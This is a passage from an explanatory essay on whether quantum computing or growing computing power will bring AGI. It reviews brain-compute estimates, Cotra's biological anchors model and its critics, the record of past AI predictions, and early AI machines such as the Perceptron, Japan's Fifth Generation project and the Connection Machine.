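Grover's quadratic gain is better established, but it has to make up for the slowness of quantum hardware. Suppose an ordinary computer takes time c to check one possibility and a quantum computer takes time q. Ignoring small constants, searching N possibilities takes Nc on the ordinary computer and √N·q on the quantum computer, so the quantum computer is faster only when N is greater than (q/c)².

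An ordinary search can also be split evenly among many processors. With P processors it takes Nc/P, so the break-even point rises to N = (Pq/c)², where the quantum and ordinary searches each take Pq²/c. With 10,000 processors, the break-even search is therefore 100 million times larger and takes 10,000 times longer than with one processor.

Suppose each check takes 1,000 operations in sequence and an ordinary processor does one operation per nanosecond, so c is a microsecond. One microsecond per operation is a very generous figure for the quantum computer. Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, assume this time for one cycle of an experiment on machines without error correction. A long search would need error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit and repeatedly checks them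 for faults. The table therefore includes an assumed figure of 100 microseconds.

| Time per quantum operation | Ordinary processors | Possibilities at break-even | Search time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1 | 10^6 | 1 second |
| 1 microsecond | 10,000 | 10^14 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 microseconds | 1 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 microseconds | 10,000 | 10^18 | 3.2 years |

On the last row's assumptions, a quantum computer would have to run for more than three years without a fatal error before it outperformed 10,000 ordinary processors. Using more quantum computers would help, but P of them speed up a Grover search only by a factor of √P. Faster quantum operations would help a great deal, because the break-even time depends on the square of q. Spiropulu and Neven likewise list long running times as a drawback of quadratic speedups. Also, AI developers train neural networks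 by following the slope of the error downhill, not by unordered search, so a quadratic speedup over blind guessing doesn't improve on their method.

### Quantum circuits that learn

Some researchers apply gradient descent to quantum circuits instead of trying to beat it. They build a circuit with adjustable settings, measure the error in its output, and change the settings a little at a time to reduce that error. This requires knowing the slope, which is how much the error changes when a setting changes. In many large circuits the slope is almost zero for nearly all settings, a problem known as a barren plateau. This happens because a flexible circuit spreads its state over an exponentially large space, where the effects of changing one setting average out.

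Suppose the typical slope halves with each extra qubit. At 40 qubits it is about one part in 10^12. Measurement results are random, and averaging M of them reduces the random error in proportion to 1/√M, so detecting the slope takes about 10^24 runs. At a microsecond per run, a single training step would take more than 30 billion years.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by making circuits shallow or giving them symmetries, which confine the state to a small part of the space. But an ordinary computer can then often track that part and simulate the circuit, though it may need some initial measurements from a quantum computer. This hasn't been proved for every circuit. Still, showing that a circuit is easy to train doesn't establish a quantum advantage, and may be a reason to doubt one.

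An experiment by IQM, a manufacturer of quantum computers, ran into the same difficulty with simulation. In *Engineered Learning Problems on Noisy Quantum Processors*, Payares, Milazzo and colleagues (2026) used 15, 30 and 45 qubits to sort data points into classes. They encoded each point in the strengths of the interactions along a chain of qubits, let the chain evolve, and measured every qubit. An ordinary classifier then sorted the points by how similar their measurements were. The team had chosen the labels so that this quantum measure of similarity would work well and a conventional one would work badly. To make sure the labels didn't just reflect one chip's noise, they repeated the smallest experiment on a different chip and the two larger ones on a different arrangement of qubits.

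The quantum method clearly outperformed conventional models that were given no information about the circuit. But an approximate simulation of the chain on an ordinary computer did about as well as the quantum chip, so Payares and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. A chain is comparatively easy to simulate because each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, and they expect two-dimensional arrangements to be harder. Even if a quantum chip did better on those, the problem would still be one designed to show an advantage. They report that large studies have found little or no benefit from quantum measures of similarity on ordinary tasks.

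### Learning from quantum and ordinary data

The prospects are better when the data are quantum states. Danaci and colleagues, at Leiden and Delft, simulated a task in which each state encodes a hidden yes-or-no function, and the learner has to say whether the function gives the same answer for two related inputs. A quantum learner can learn from training examples which measurement to make. The competing learner must first measure every state in a fixed way, but can then use unlimited conventional computing power. They calculate that, with 30 to 40 noisy qubits, the competing learner would need months or even years of measurements to match the quantum learner. They extrapolated the quantum learner's accuracy from simulations of at most 22 qubits, and call the task contrived.

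Learning of this kind might one day improve sensors or laboratory instruments. It has little bearing on AGI, because the text, images and sound that people learn from are not quantum states.

Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at Google or the quantum computing company Oratomic, deal directly with ordinary data. Their proof is the best recent evidence for quantum machine learning. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM by feeding the quantum computer one example at a time and discarding each one after use. Each example slightly rotates the amplitude that belongs to it, and the rotations add up.

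A function with four possible inputs might return 1 for the third input and 0 for the rest. If 400 random examples arrive, the third input comes up about 100 times. Each time, the machine rotates that input's amplitude by 1/200 of a full turn, so the amplitude makes about half a turn in total, which reverses its sign. This records the function in the machine's amplitudes without storing any examples. The record is approximate because the third input might come up 91 times or 109. For the same total error, an algorithm that queries the function Q times needs about Q² times as many examples as one that queries it once.

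With this method, Zhao and colleagues proved that a very small quantum computer can classify data, find the main pattern in them or solve linear equations. The number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, N, while a conventional machine that sees the same number of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to N. If the data keep changing but the underlying rule stays roughly the same, a conventional machine with too little memory needs vastly more examples. The proof doesn't rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for conventional machines.

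Using ordinary computers rather than a quantum device, they also estimated the gain on real data, including film reviews to sort into positive and negative and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. They calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would do as well as conventional methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory, counting each stored number as one qubit.

A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte at eight bytes each, which is less memory than a phone has. The gain would matter only for data too large to store, and AI developers generally store their training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional machine with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice, because its operations are quicker. They proved the limits on conventional machines with specially constructed data, and correctly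 point out that any method that works on all data must also work on that data. But the methods behind today's AI are useful without that guarantee. The comparison on real data also left out methods tailored to each data set.

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) describes what running the method would require. The quantum state has to survive while the whole stream of examples passes through, and new examples have to control a computation already in progress. Current quantum computers usually accept complete jobs and return the results afterwards, so Markidis first processed the examples on an ordinary computer and turned them into a finished circuit, using DNA sequence matching as a test. The circuits were still too long for current machines, and preparing them in advance loses the guaranteed memory saving. According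 to *Major US quantum opportunity lies in supply chain, PsiQuantum co-founder says* (Jones, 2026), experts expect the first large machine with reliable error correction around 2029, a year after Rose's date for machines that can do everything people can.

### What would make the AGI claim credible

To support even a speed-up claim about AGI, a quantum computer would have to improve something general AI systems depend on, such as training a language model to a given level of skill. The test would have to count the time and computing resources needed to load the data and correct errors, and compare the quantum computer with the best ordinary chips and algorithms available at the time. Outside teams should also have tried and failed to simulate the quantum part on ordinary computers. If all this held and the advantage grew with the size of the model, it would be reasonable to expect quantum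 computers to bring AGI sooner or make it cheaper.

Supporters of the claim that artificial general intelligence requires a quantum computer would have to identify something the human mind can do that ordinary computers could match only with exponentially more time or memory. Chapman's version also needs evidence that neurons use quantum effects to compute in a way that ordinary methods can't approximate. Finding long-lived quantum states in the brain, such as those Penrose and Hameroff propose, would not be enough, because those states might contribute nothing to thought.

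Spiropulu and Neven write that it is not yet known whether the theoretical advantages of quantum methods matter in the practice of machine learning. They explain that researchers find out which learning methods work mostly by trying them, and that today's quantum computers are too small to try quantum methods on data sets of practical size.

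## Forecasts that date AI by computing power

Many forecasters expect AGI to run on ordinary computers. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, project how fast computers will get cheaper, and expect AGI at about the time when a machine that can perform that much computation becomes affordable. This is a sufficiency claim about any computer that is fast enough. Unlike most such claims, it includes a date and an estimate of the computing power required.

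### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. To find out how much power they would need, he started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare its work with that of a computer program. Moravec's calculation has three steps:

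1. About a million nerve fibres carry signals out of the retina. Each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

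Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would match the human brain's computing power in the 2020s. To check his estimate of that power, he used Deep Blue, whose special chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, so the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had been 100 times slower, one part in 3,000 might have seemed plausible too.

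Moravec had already revised his own figures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of by size, which gave 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. His predicted date for AI itself changed much more. His 1988 book *Mind Children* put it at around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13. A later magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, predicted that by 2050 robots with computers running at 10^14 would start to rival human intelligence.

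### Why the estimates differ so much

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. This is a paraphrase by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as a partly invented dialogue. Multiplying 10^14 synapses by 200 signals a second also gives 2 × 10^16, but 200 a second is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire, and most fire far less often.

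*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares several ways of estimating that power. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for it. The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons. He takes the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and thinks neurons probably fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

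That range assumes that the brain's other processes, such as slower chemical signals, add little to the total. Carlsmith thinks this is probably true because those processes are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals, but he stresses that neuroscientists haven't settled the question.

He also reworked Moravec's method. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina does things like anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Recent neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. It is also unclear how to scale up from the retina, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

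| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec: retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec: retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith: signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith: Moravec's retina figure, scaled in various ways | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Carlsmith: neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
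| A large neural network for every neuron | about 10^21 |

The highest estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is a billion times the lowest. Most of the spread comes from disagreement over how much of the brain's detail matters for thinking. Reproducing only the retina's edge detection, for example, takes far less computation than predicting every signal the retina sends. Neuroscientists can't yet say which details a machine could leave out, and they can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal.

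Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. These are estimates of what would be enough, which is easier to show than what is necessary. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build another bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

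Forecasters criticized for rough estimates can fairly reply that, when computing power grows exponentially, a large error in the amount needed causes a much smaller error in the date. If the price of computing halves every two years, being wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than seven years. Even so, the range from 10^13 to 10^17 corresponds to about 27 years, and the range in the table to about 60.

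### What fast enough computers brought

Moravec's forecast of the hardware was very good. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a V100, a GPU made for AI work, cost about $10,000 and could do up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. That matches Moravec's estimate for the brain if one FLOP counts as one of his instructions. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 20 times Kurzweil's figure and above the top of Carlsmith's main range. Kurzweil was much too optimistic about price. Reaching his figure in 2020 would have taken about 200 V100s, or $2 million. A single newer GPU now exceeds Moravec's estimate.

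But the V100 did not give its buyers a machine with human intelligence. Chips of that kind made it practical to train and run neural networks that recognise images and write text, which is much of what Moravec expected from faster hardware. Even GPT-5 fell well short of AGI on the measure Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

One reason is that a brain-like computation needs other resources besides FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain without enough memory to store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. A chip can match the brain's rate of arithmetic and still spend most of its time waiting for data.

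The more important reason that hardware as fast as the brain may not produce AGI is that somebody also has to make the software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and gave further arguments for why the software would follow. In machine learning, training produces the software and takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A single V100 GPU running constantly at top speed would need about 32 years to do that, while the Fugaku supercomputer could in principle do it in three days. So the brain's running rate can be used to estimate when someone could afford to run an AGI, but they might not be able to afford to train it until much later.

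### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of when training would become affordable. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report, estimates when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its model compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation the largest AI project could use in each future year.

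Cotra used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate the first quantity. Some are based on training a neural network about as large as a brain. The computation required depends heavily on how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network uses 10^15 FLOP for each second of activity and learns from 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each lasts an hour, it takes about 4 × 10^31, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10^35.

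The highest anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during the evolution that led to humans, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra gave each anchor a weight. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra reserved 10% of the total weight for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

The second quantity depends on the price of computing, how much developers will spend, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

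### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks no forecast of this kind can work, however careful the biology. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike an engineer's, and he sees no reason why the first AGI should need a similar amount.

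Yudkowsky compares the argument from computation to one about electricity. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky says they would reject the argument from computation too if they knew how brains and future AGIs used computation. He accepts that Cotra accounted for training, which Moravec had omitted, but thinks this only replaced one irrelevant biological number with another.

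Yudkowsky also tests the idea that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a fixed task. If that amount halves every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, the methods of 2006 with about 50 times as much computation should match any AI of 2021. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Some later progress made new things possible, and a forecaster who describes it as a reduction in the computation old methods need will misjudge what happens next.

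Cotra answered part of this by arguing that once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the model gives a rough latest date for transformative AI, and new methods would only make it arrive sooner. The argument assumes that the expensive route works. If no amount of training on a brain-sized network produces general intelligence, being able to afford that training sets no limit on the date.

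Yudkowsky also complains that the answer looks suspiciously familiar, citing Charles Platt's half-serious law that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Cotra's median in 2020 was about thirty years away too. This pattern is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that the method is wrong. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a forecast from the early 2000s that put it thirty years away will have been right.

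### How the model looks in 2026

In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that Cotra was right about the hard parts. He found that AI had improved mainly because developers used more computation, and that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices had been close. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and says that current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

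He mainly blames one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that it would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%, a threefold gain. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. That is faster than 30% a year, but Cotra adjusted the rate down, reasoning that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study. Cotra had said openly that the estimate of algorithmic progress had the least research behind it of any part of the model.

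The assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the forecast by several years. Alexander says the model has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, the trillionfold increase takes about 18 years with 30% annual algorithmic progress and less than 12 with threefold progress. Changing the length of a training example from an hour to a year raises the requirement almost 10,000-fold, but at the faster rate it adds less than four years. The growth rates therefore matter more than the biology that people argued about most. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

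Another 2026 essay, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, rejects this defence, arguing that Yudkowsky's method produced a better forecast and that Cotra's was unsound from the start. Rough estimates work when each input is about right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the inputs, the result can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other bad estimates doesn't help. The essay takes the nematodes as a warning sign that the process for choosing anchors had lost touch with reality.

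The two essays also disagree about whether the kind of change Yudkowsky expected has happened. Since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it explains much of the recent speed-up and that it changed the relation between computation and ability that Cotra relied on.

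The essay is too quick to declare a winner, because nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, and Yudkowsky gave few dates, though Alexander mentions a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030. So far, one of Cotra's inputs has failed. The steady gains from computation since 2020 count against Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity, because computing power has been a much better guide to AI's abilities than wattage. But these gains show only that more computation brings more ability, not how much is needed for AGI, which the biological anchors were supposed to estimate.

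Cotra judged that AI in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on another criticism of this estimate, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. He points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

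### The record of dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found 257 predictions about AI published between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years and no sign of convergence. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come. Platt's law therefore roughly describes people's habits, although his thirty years is a little long.

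Because of a mistake, the same paper reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, which became a popular reason to ignore experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the data set has no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an expert who gave an argument instead of an intuition counted as a non-expert. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

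Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, and Katja Grace published the results:

| Forecaster | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, with people who work on general intelligence expecting it soonest, but Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The percentages are consistent with as few as 13 predictions from AGI researchers and 8 from the "others". The table also doesn't show which group's predictions are more accurate. AGI researchers may know more than other people, or they may have chosen the field because they already believed AGI was close.

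The comparison, though mistaken, did show that predictions based on expert authority looked much like those based on other grounds. Grace suspects it is fairly random whether forecasters give reasons on a particular occasion. Kurzweil's dates, for example, hardly depend on whether he mentions the growth of computing power. If that is common, some forecasters may be using hardware to explain a date they already believed.

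### When expert judgement is reliable

Armstrong and colleagues draw on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that the quality of experts' judgement depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. They do badly with unique events, human behaviour and problems where they disagree about the basic facts. Predicting when AGI will arrive has nearly all the features that make experts do badly. It will arrive only once, and a forecaster who says "thirty years" may not live long enough to learn whether the prediction was right.

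Forecasting chip performance is much easier, because manufacturers release new chips every year and anyone can measure them. This is probably why Moravec was right about the speed of computers in the 2020s and wrong about AI in 2010. He had decades of feedback on computing power but none on how much of it a mind requires. Readers who see the hardware forecast succeed may trust the AI forecast more than they should.

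The distinction between grind and insight supports the same conclusion. Computing power grows through grind, and the efforts of thousands of engineers average out into a fairly smooth curve. Armstrong and colleagues think that few forecasters have made a convincing case that AGI needs only grind. Their best example of such a case is the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it, which replaces the problem of understanding intelligence with a long list of engineering tasks. The case for grind has since grown stronger, because developers have repeatedly got better results by training large neural networks with more computation. But they also needed new methods, and Cotra misjudged how fast methods would improve.

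The organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name were too optimistic despite their expertise. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer. They expected significant progress in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade, and he was right about many of the difficulties. He went too far, though, in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

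A forecaster's record is better evidence than a reputation, provided that somebody else does the scoring. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
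|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Of the Kurzweil predictions assessed, 42% were at least weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive because many of the predictions were specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

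Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement, because someone who scores himself so generously isn't learning much from his mistakes. The volunteers scored only his predictions of what computers would do by 2009. Their score gives some support to his ten-year technology projections, but it doesn't test his claim that a machine with the brain's computing power will have human intelligence.

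## Machines built to produce AI, from the Perceptron to Blue Brain

Moravec and Kurzweil expected the computer industry to supply the machines in their forecasts. Other people designed machines specifically to produce AI. Their predictions are easier to check because most came with a specification, a budget and a date. Five of the best-known efforts are the Perceptron, Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Connection Machine, the CAM-Brain Machine and the Blue Brain project.

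### The Perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the Perceptron, a design for a machine that would learn to recognise what it saw, to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", but gave no date for any of this.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, was more careful. He thought a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, with speech translation one stage further off. He expected a working model within a year and no practical applications in the immediate future. But he also claimed that no digital computer could approach the perceptron in speed and flexibility.

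The perceptron that reporters saw was a program running on an ordinary computer, an IBM 704. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) explains that the 704 calculated, one unit at a time, the signal each unit would have sent in a physical machine. The same article said that the perceptron organised what it saw because of its structure, without having to execute a logical program.

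In the physical machine, light sensors connect at random to "association units". Each unit switches on when its input passes a threshold and sends a signal of adjustable strength to a response unit. The response unit adds up the signals and outputs yes if the total is positive. When the machine wrongly outputs no, the trainer raises the signal strength of every association unit that was on, and when it wrongly outputs yes, the trainer lowers those strengths. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the strengths gives the right output for every example, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

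His team at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory first showed the finished machine, the Mark I, in June 1960, about a year late. It had 400 sensors and 512 association units, and stored its connection strengths in electrical dials turned by motors. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960) reports that the machine identified all 26 letters of one typeface without error after seeing each letter 40 times. When the team added other typefaces, it was right 79% of the time. It also learned to tell E from X perfectly even when a trainer deliberately gave it the wrong answer 30% of the time.

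The Mark I worked, but it fell short of the 1958 announcement, which had promised recognition without any human training. Rosenblatt himself said in 1960 that the machine could do only the simplest pattern recognition and was interesting for its principles.

Its main weakness was that it had only one layer of adjustable strengths. Such a layer cannot, for example, detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and the layer outputs yes when ax + by is greater than a threshold t, where a and b are the adjustable strengths. If it outputs yes whenever exactly one input is 1, then a and b are each greater than t, so a + b is greater than 2t. If it outputs no when both inputs are 0, then t is at least 0, so 2t is at least t. Together these make a + b greater than t, so the layer wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1.

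The Mark I's fixed random wiring could get around this difficulty in small cases by combining inputs first. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the difficulty returns on a larger scale. If each association unit receives input from only a limited number of points, no perceptron of this kind can determine whether a figure is in one piece on images of every size. Larger machines of the same design wouldn't have solved this. A method for training several layers at once, which became widely known in the 1980s, did help, and researchers ran it on ordinary computers.

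### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called the fifth generation of computers. The announced aim was a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, according to the 1989 Los Angeles Times report *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut*. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, recalls that the project's technical language was vaguer and gave the ultimate goal as integrated hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing". The project was also meant to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

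Its designers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the machine looks up her children and then theirs. If she has four children, four processors can each look up the children of one, so the designers planned "parallel inference machines" in which many processors would work on a single question.

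Parallel hardware helps less than it seems to when a problem requires a long search. Suppose ten rules could apply at every step of an argument. There are then a thousand possible three-step arguments and a million six-step ones. A machine with 1,000 processors, all perfectly busy, can search only three steps further than a single processor can in the same time. To reason well, it needs a way to pick out the rules worth trying, which parallel hardware doesn't provide.

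The project did build its machines. In 1989 its leaders brought a 16-processor machine to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and said they had a 64-processor one that was too heavy to transport. Tech Monitor reported that the targets for the last stage were 1,000 processors, 500 times the speed of the best conventional mainframes, and the ability to interpret human speech. Sten-Åke Tärnlund, a computer scientist who evaluated the results for the project, wrote in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the final machines performed about 100 million logical inferences a second. He concluded that they had exceeded the original speed target, though he said the unit might not be quite the same as in the original plan. He also judged that the designs could grow beyond 1,000 processors.

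But the machine at Argonne didn't talk, and the project's leaders conceded that they hadn't made the advances in AI they had expected. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the research, said that the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, and that progress toward it was very satisfactory. An early warning came in 1983, when nobody at the project's central institute was working on how to give programs common sense, which a machine needs to talk with people.

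Several experts in logic programming rated the project highly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success. He disclosed that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, lectured at the project's first conference and spent two weeks at the institute in 1990. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, found the plan as relevant as it had been in 1982. Tärnlund wrote that he would judge the project by its practical research plan and not by its vision, and that choice largely explains the high ratings.

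A New York Times article from June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and hadn't produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The path chosen in 1982 had seemed wise, but the industry had since gone in another direction. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information-processing society, still describes the result as the world's fastest and largest computer for knowledge information processing, which may be true, though few others were building computers for that purpose.

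### The Connection Machine

Tärnlund contrasted the Japanese machines with an American rival, the Connection Machine, which he thought was suited only to particular problems. Its inventor, Danny Hillis, had designed it for AI and co-founded a company to build it, which he named Thinking Machines. In his 1985 book about the machine, he predicted that people would some day, perhaps soon, build a machine that could do what a human mind does. He thought it would have to process information faster than a conventional computer was ever likely to. That is close to a necessity claim, though he gave no firm date.

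The first model had 65,536 simple processors, each with 4,096 bits of memory and able to handle one bit at a time. They all carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. Hillis wanted to store knowledge as a network of concepts, with a processor for each concept and messages passing along the links between them. If a user asked which birds can't fly, every processor assigned to a kind of bird could check its entry at the same time.

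Hillis needed a way for any processor to reach any other without a wire between every pair. He put 16 processors on each of 4,096 chips and gave each chip a 12-digit binary address. He wired each chip to the 12 chips whose addresses differed from its own in one digit. A message could then travel between any two chips in at most 12 steps, with each step moving it to a chip whose address matched the destination's in one more digit.

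The machine worked, and Thinking Machines sold it to laboratories and companies. Some customers used it for AI tasks such as searching large collections of text, but it became best known in scientific computing, for problems such as the flow of air or the behaviour of subatomic particles. These problems suit the design because they repeat the same calculation at every point of a grid. The second model added chips for arithmetic on real numbers, which is far more important in scientific computing than in concept networks.

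The company's last design, the CM-5, used standard commercial processors instead of the tens of thousands of tiny ones in earlier models. In June 1993, a CM-5 at Los Alamos led the first TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy protection. Its customers had bought its machines as supercomputers and had not taken up its theory of thinking machines.

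### The CAM-Brain Machine

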